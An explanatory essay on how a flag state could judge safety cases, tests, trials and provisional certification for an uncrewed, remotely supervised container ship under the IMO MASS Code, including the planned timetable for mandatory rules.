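The company now has simulations, sea trials, operator tests and a hazard analysis, and the flag state has to judge whether together they are enough to show that the ship is safe. The company can present them in a safety case, which consists of a claim about the ship, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each smaller claim.

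For the container ship with nobody aboard and a remote operator who watches three ships, the claim is that the operator can take control within the time budget whenever the ship needs a person. The argument is that the operator can do this if the first four claims in the table are true, and that the fifth, if true, limits the harm when the operator is late.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
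|---|---|---|
| The system detects early enough that it needs a person | Simulated encounters, tests of the monitor on unusual images | The tests contain only scenes that someone thought of |
| The request reaches the operator | Measurements of the data link along the route | Fog or storms may affect several ships at once |
| The operator understands the situation in time | At least 59 timed tests without a failure | Operators may be slower after months without an alarm |
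| The operator's commands take effect at once | Full-scale tests of the override | The tests may not include a frozen computer |
| The ship reaches a fallback state if nobody answers | Full-scale tests on each part of the route | The fallback may not suit the surroundings |

The first claim is the weakest. The company can reduce doubts about the other claims with more measurements, but more encounters of familiar kinds provide little evidence about a scene that nobody has listed. The other claims don't make up for this, because if the system mistakes the divers' boat for an ordinary one, it neither calls the operator nor enters a fallback state. If the monitor detects 80% of such scenes, at most 80% of them can lead to a handover, however good the workstation is.

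An honest safety case would therefore restrict its claim to conditions in which the system has been shown to detect its own limits. For other conditions, it would need a separate argument based on protection that doesn't depend on the system recognising the scene, such as a low speed near diving sites or an operator who watches the camera picture throughout a harbour approach.

A general drawback of safety cases is that the company writing one is looking for evidence that its ship is safe. A reviewer paid to argue that it is unsafe would probably find more gaps than one who checks whether every box in the table is filled in.

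### The five steps of approval

Chapter 6 of the MASS Code provides the process in which a flag state would review such evidence. It has five steps, which may overlap:

1. **Preliminary design development.** The company describes how the ship will operate, submits a first risk assessment and proposes an approval basis, the document that sets out what it has to demonstrate.
2. **Preliminary design approval.** It adds a full risk assessment, a summary of which tasks people and software perform, a list of deviations from existing rules, and a plan for testing.
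3. **Testing and simulation.** It carries out the plan and reports the results, which may force changes to the design documents or to the plan itself.
4. **Final approval.** It links each requirement to a test result and explains why the ship is as safe as the rules intend. After an initial survey, the ship can receive its certificate.
5. **Operation.** Surveyors inspect the ship every year, and it has to keep to any conditions the flag state has imposed.

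The explanation in the fourth step serves many of the purposes of a safety case. The Code doesn't express the required level of safety as a number. The company and the flag state agree on the criteria for each ship, so one flag state could require evidence that failures occur no more than once in 10,000 hours, and another could require much less.

The second step probably matters most for unfamiliar conditions, because that is when the company decides what to test. The plan should consider "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing", the system's reaction to faults, and its fallback states. For the container ship, an incorrect input might be an AIS message that gives a fishing boat a speed of 300 knots. An unexpected sequence might be a radar that freezes for ten seconds and then delivers all the old echoes at once. A timing test could have the operator accept a request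 to take control just as the software withdraws it.

Engineers have to invent these test inputs, which limits how unexpected they can be. They can test a wider range by having a program generate thousands of random or damaged messages, a technique called fuzzing. Fuzzing works well for data with a fixed format, such as AIS, but badly for camera images, because random pixels look like noise and will almost never form a flag or a burning boat.

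### What only the real ship can show

The Code recommends model tests or simulations before the first full-scale test, but simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". The Code doesn't specify how many hours the ship should sail or in what conditions. The company can't arrange a storm for the trial and wouldn't start a real fire on board to test the software, so many rare conditions will be tested only in simulation, regardless of the rule.

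The rule is still worthwhile, because a full-scale trial can show whether the simulator is accurate. If the ship needs 300 metres to turn in the simulator but 340 at sea, an encounter that left 30 metres between two ships in the simulator could be a collision at sea. A good trial would repeat a few dozen simulated manoeuvres at sea, including the closest passes that are safe to try, and compare the ship's tracks with the simulated ones. It would also trigger every fallback state, for example by cutting the data link on each stretch of the route.

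### Sailing before the tests are finished

A new ship needs permission to sail before it can collect experience at sea. Under the Code, a provisional certificate lets the ship and its remote operations centre start operating during the third step. Before that, the company must test the individual systems, and the flag state must accept any simulation results. The certificate limits the tests to a certain area and period. The ship should also have extra protection that the final design may lack, such as a different mode of operation. For the container ship, this could be a crew on the bridge. The first stage of Japan's inspection follows a similar idea.

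A crew makes the trial safer but makes its results harder to interpret. If officers take the controls whenever the software seems about to make a mistake, the ship may sail for years without a recorded failure. The company should therefore log every intervention and replay it in the simulator to find out what would have happened without it. If officers intervened 12 times in a thousand hours and the replays show that three of those interventions prevented a collision, that is evidence that the system is dangerous.

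The Code calls for an approved ship to be surveyed again after major modifications, which can include software updates that may affect a system's "compatibility, security and stability". It is unclear whether retraining a network always counts as one, but it should, because the effect on the ship's behaviour is so hard to predict. A ship also loses its certificate when it moves to another flag, and the new flag state should issue one only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies. This prevents a company from having its ship approved by a lenient flag state and then moving the certificate elsewhere.

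### From a voluntary code to a binding one

The Code will stay voluntary for at least two years, according to MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships*. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the timetable that followed the session in May 2026:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee re-establishes its working group to develop a framework for an experience-building phase |
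| 2028 | IMO develops the mandatory code and considers a new chapter of the SOLAS treaty |
| By 1 July 2030 | IMO adopts the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code enters into force |

No decision from the December session is on record yet, so the reporting requirements for companies and flag states during the experience-building phase remain open. They matter because the phase is short compared with the testing times above. A ship that sails 5,000 hours a year will log 10,000 hours between July 2026 and July 2028. Three ships with the same software could together reach the 30,000 hours needed to show a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours, but only if nothing failed and the software didn't change.

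Few companies have three such ships, so the flag states would have to pool their data. Hours and accidents alone would be of little use, so reports should also include the software version, the conditions, each intervention and each false alarm. IMO could add the most instructive cases to a shared library of test scenarios. If a camera system on one ship failed to detect a divers' flag, every later ship would have to pass a test on detecting one.
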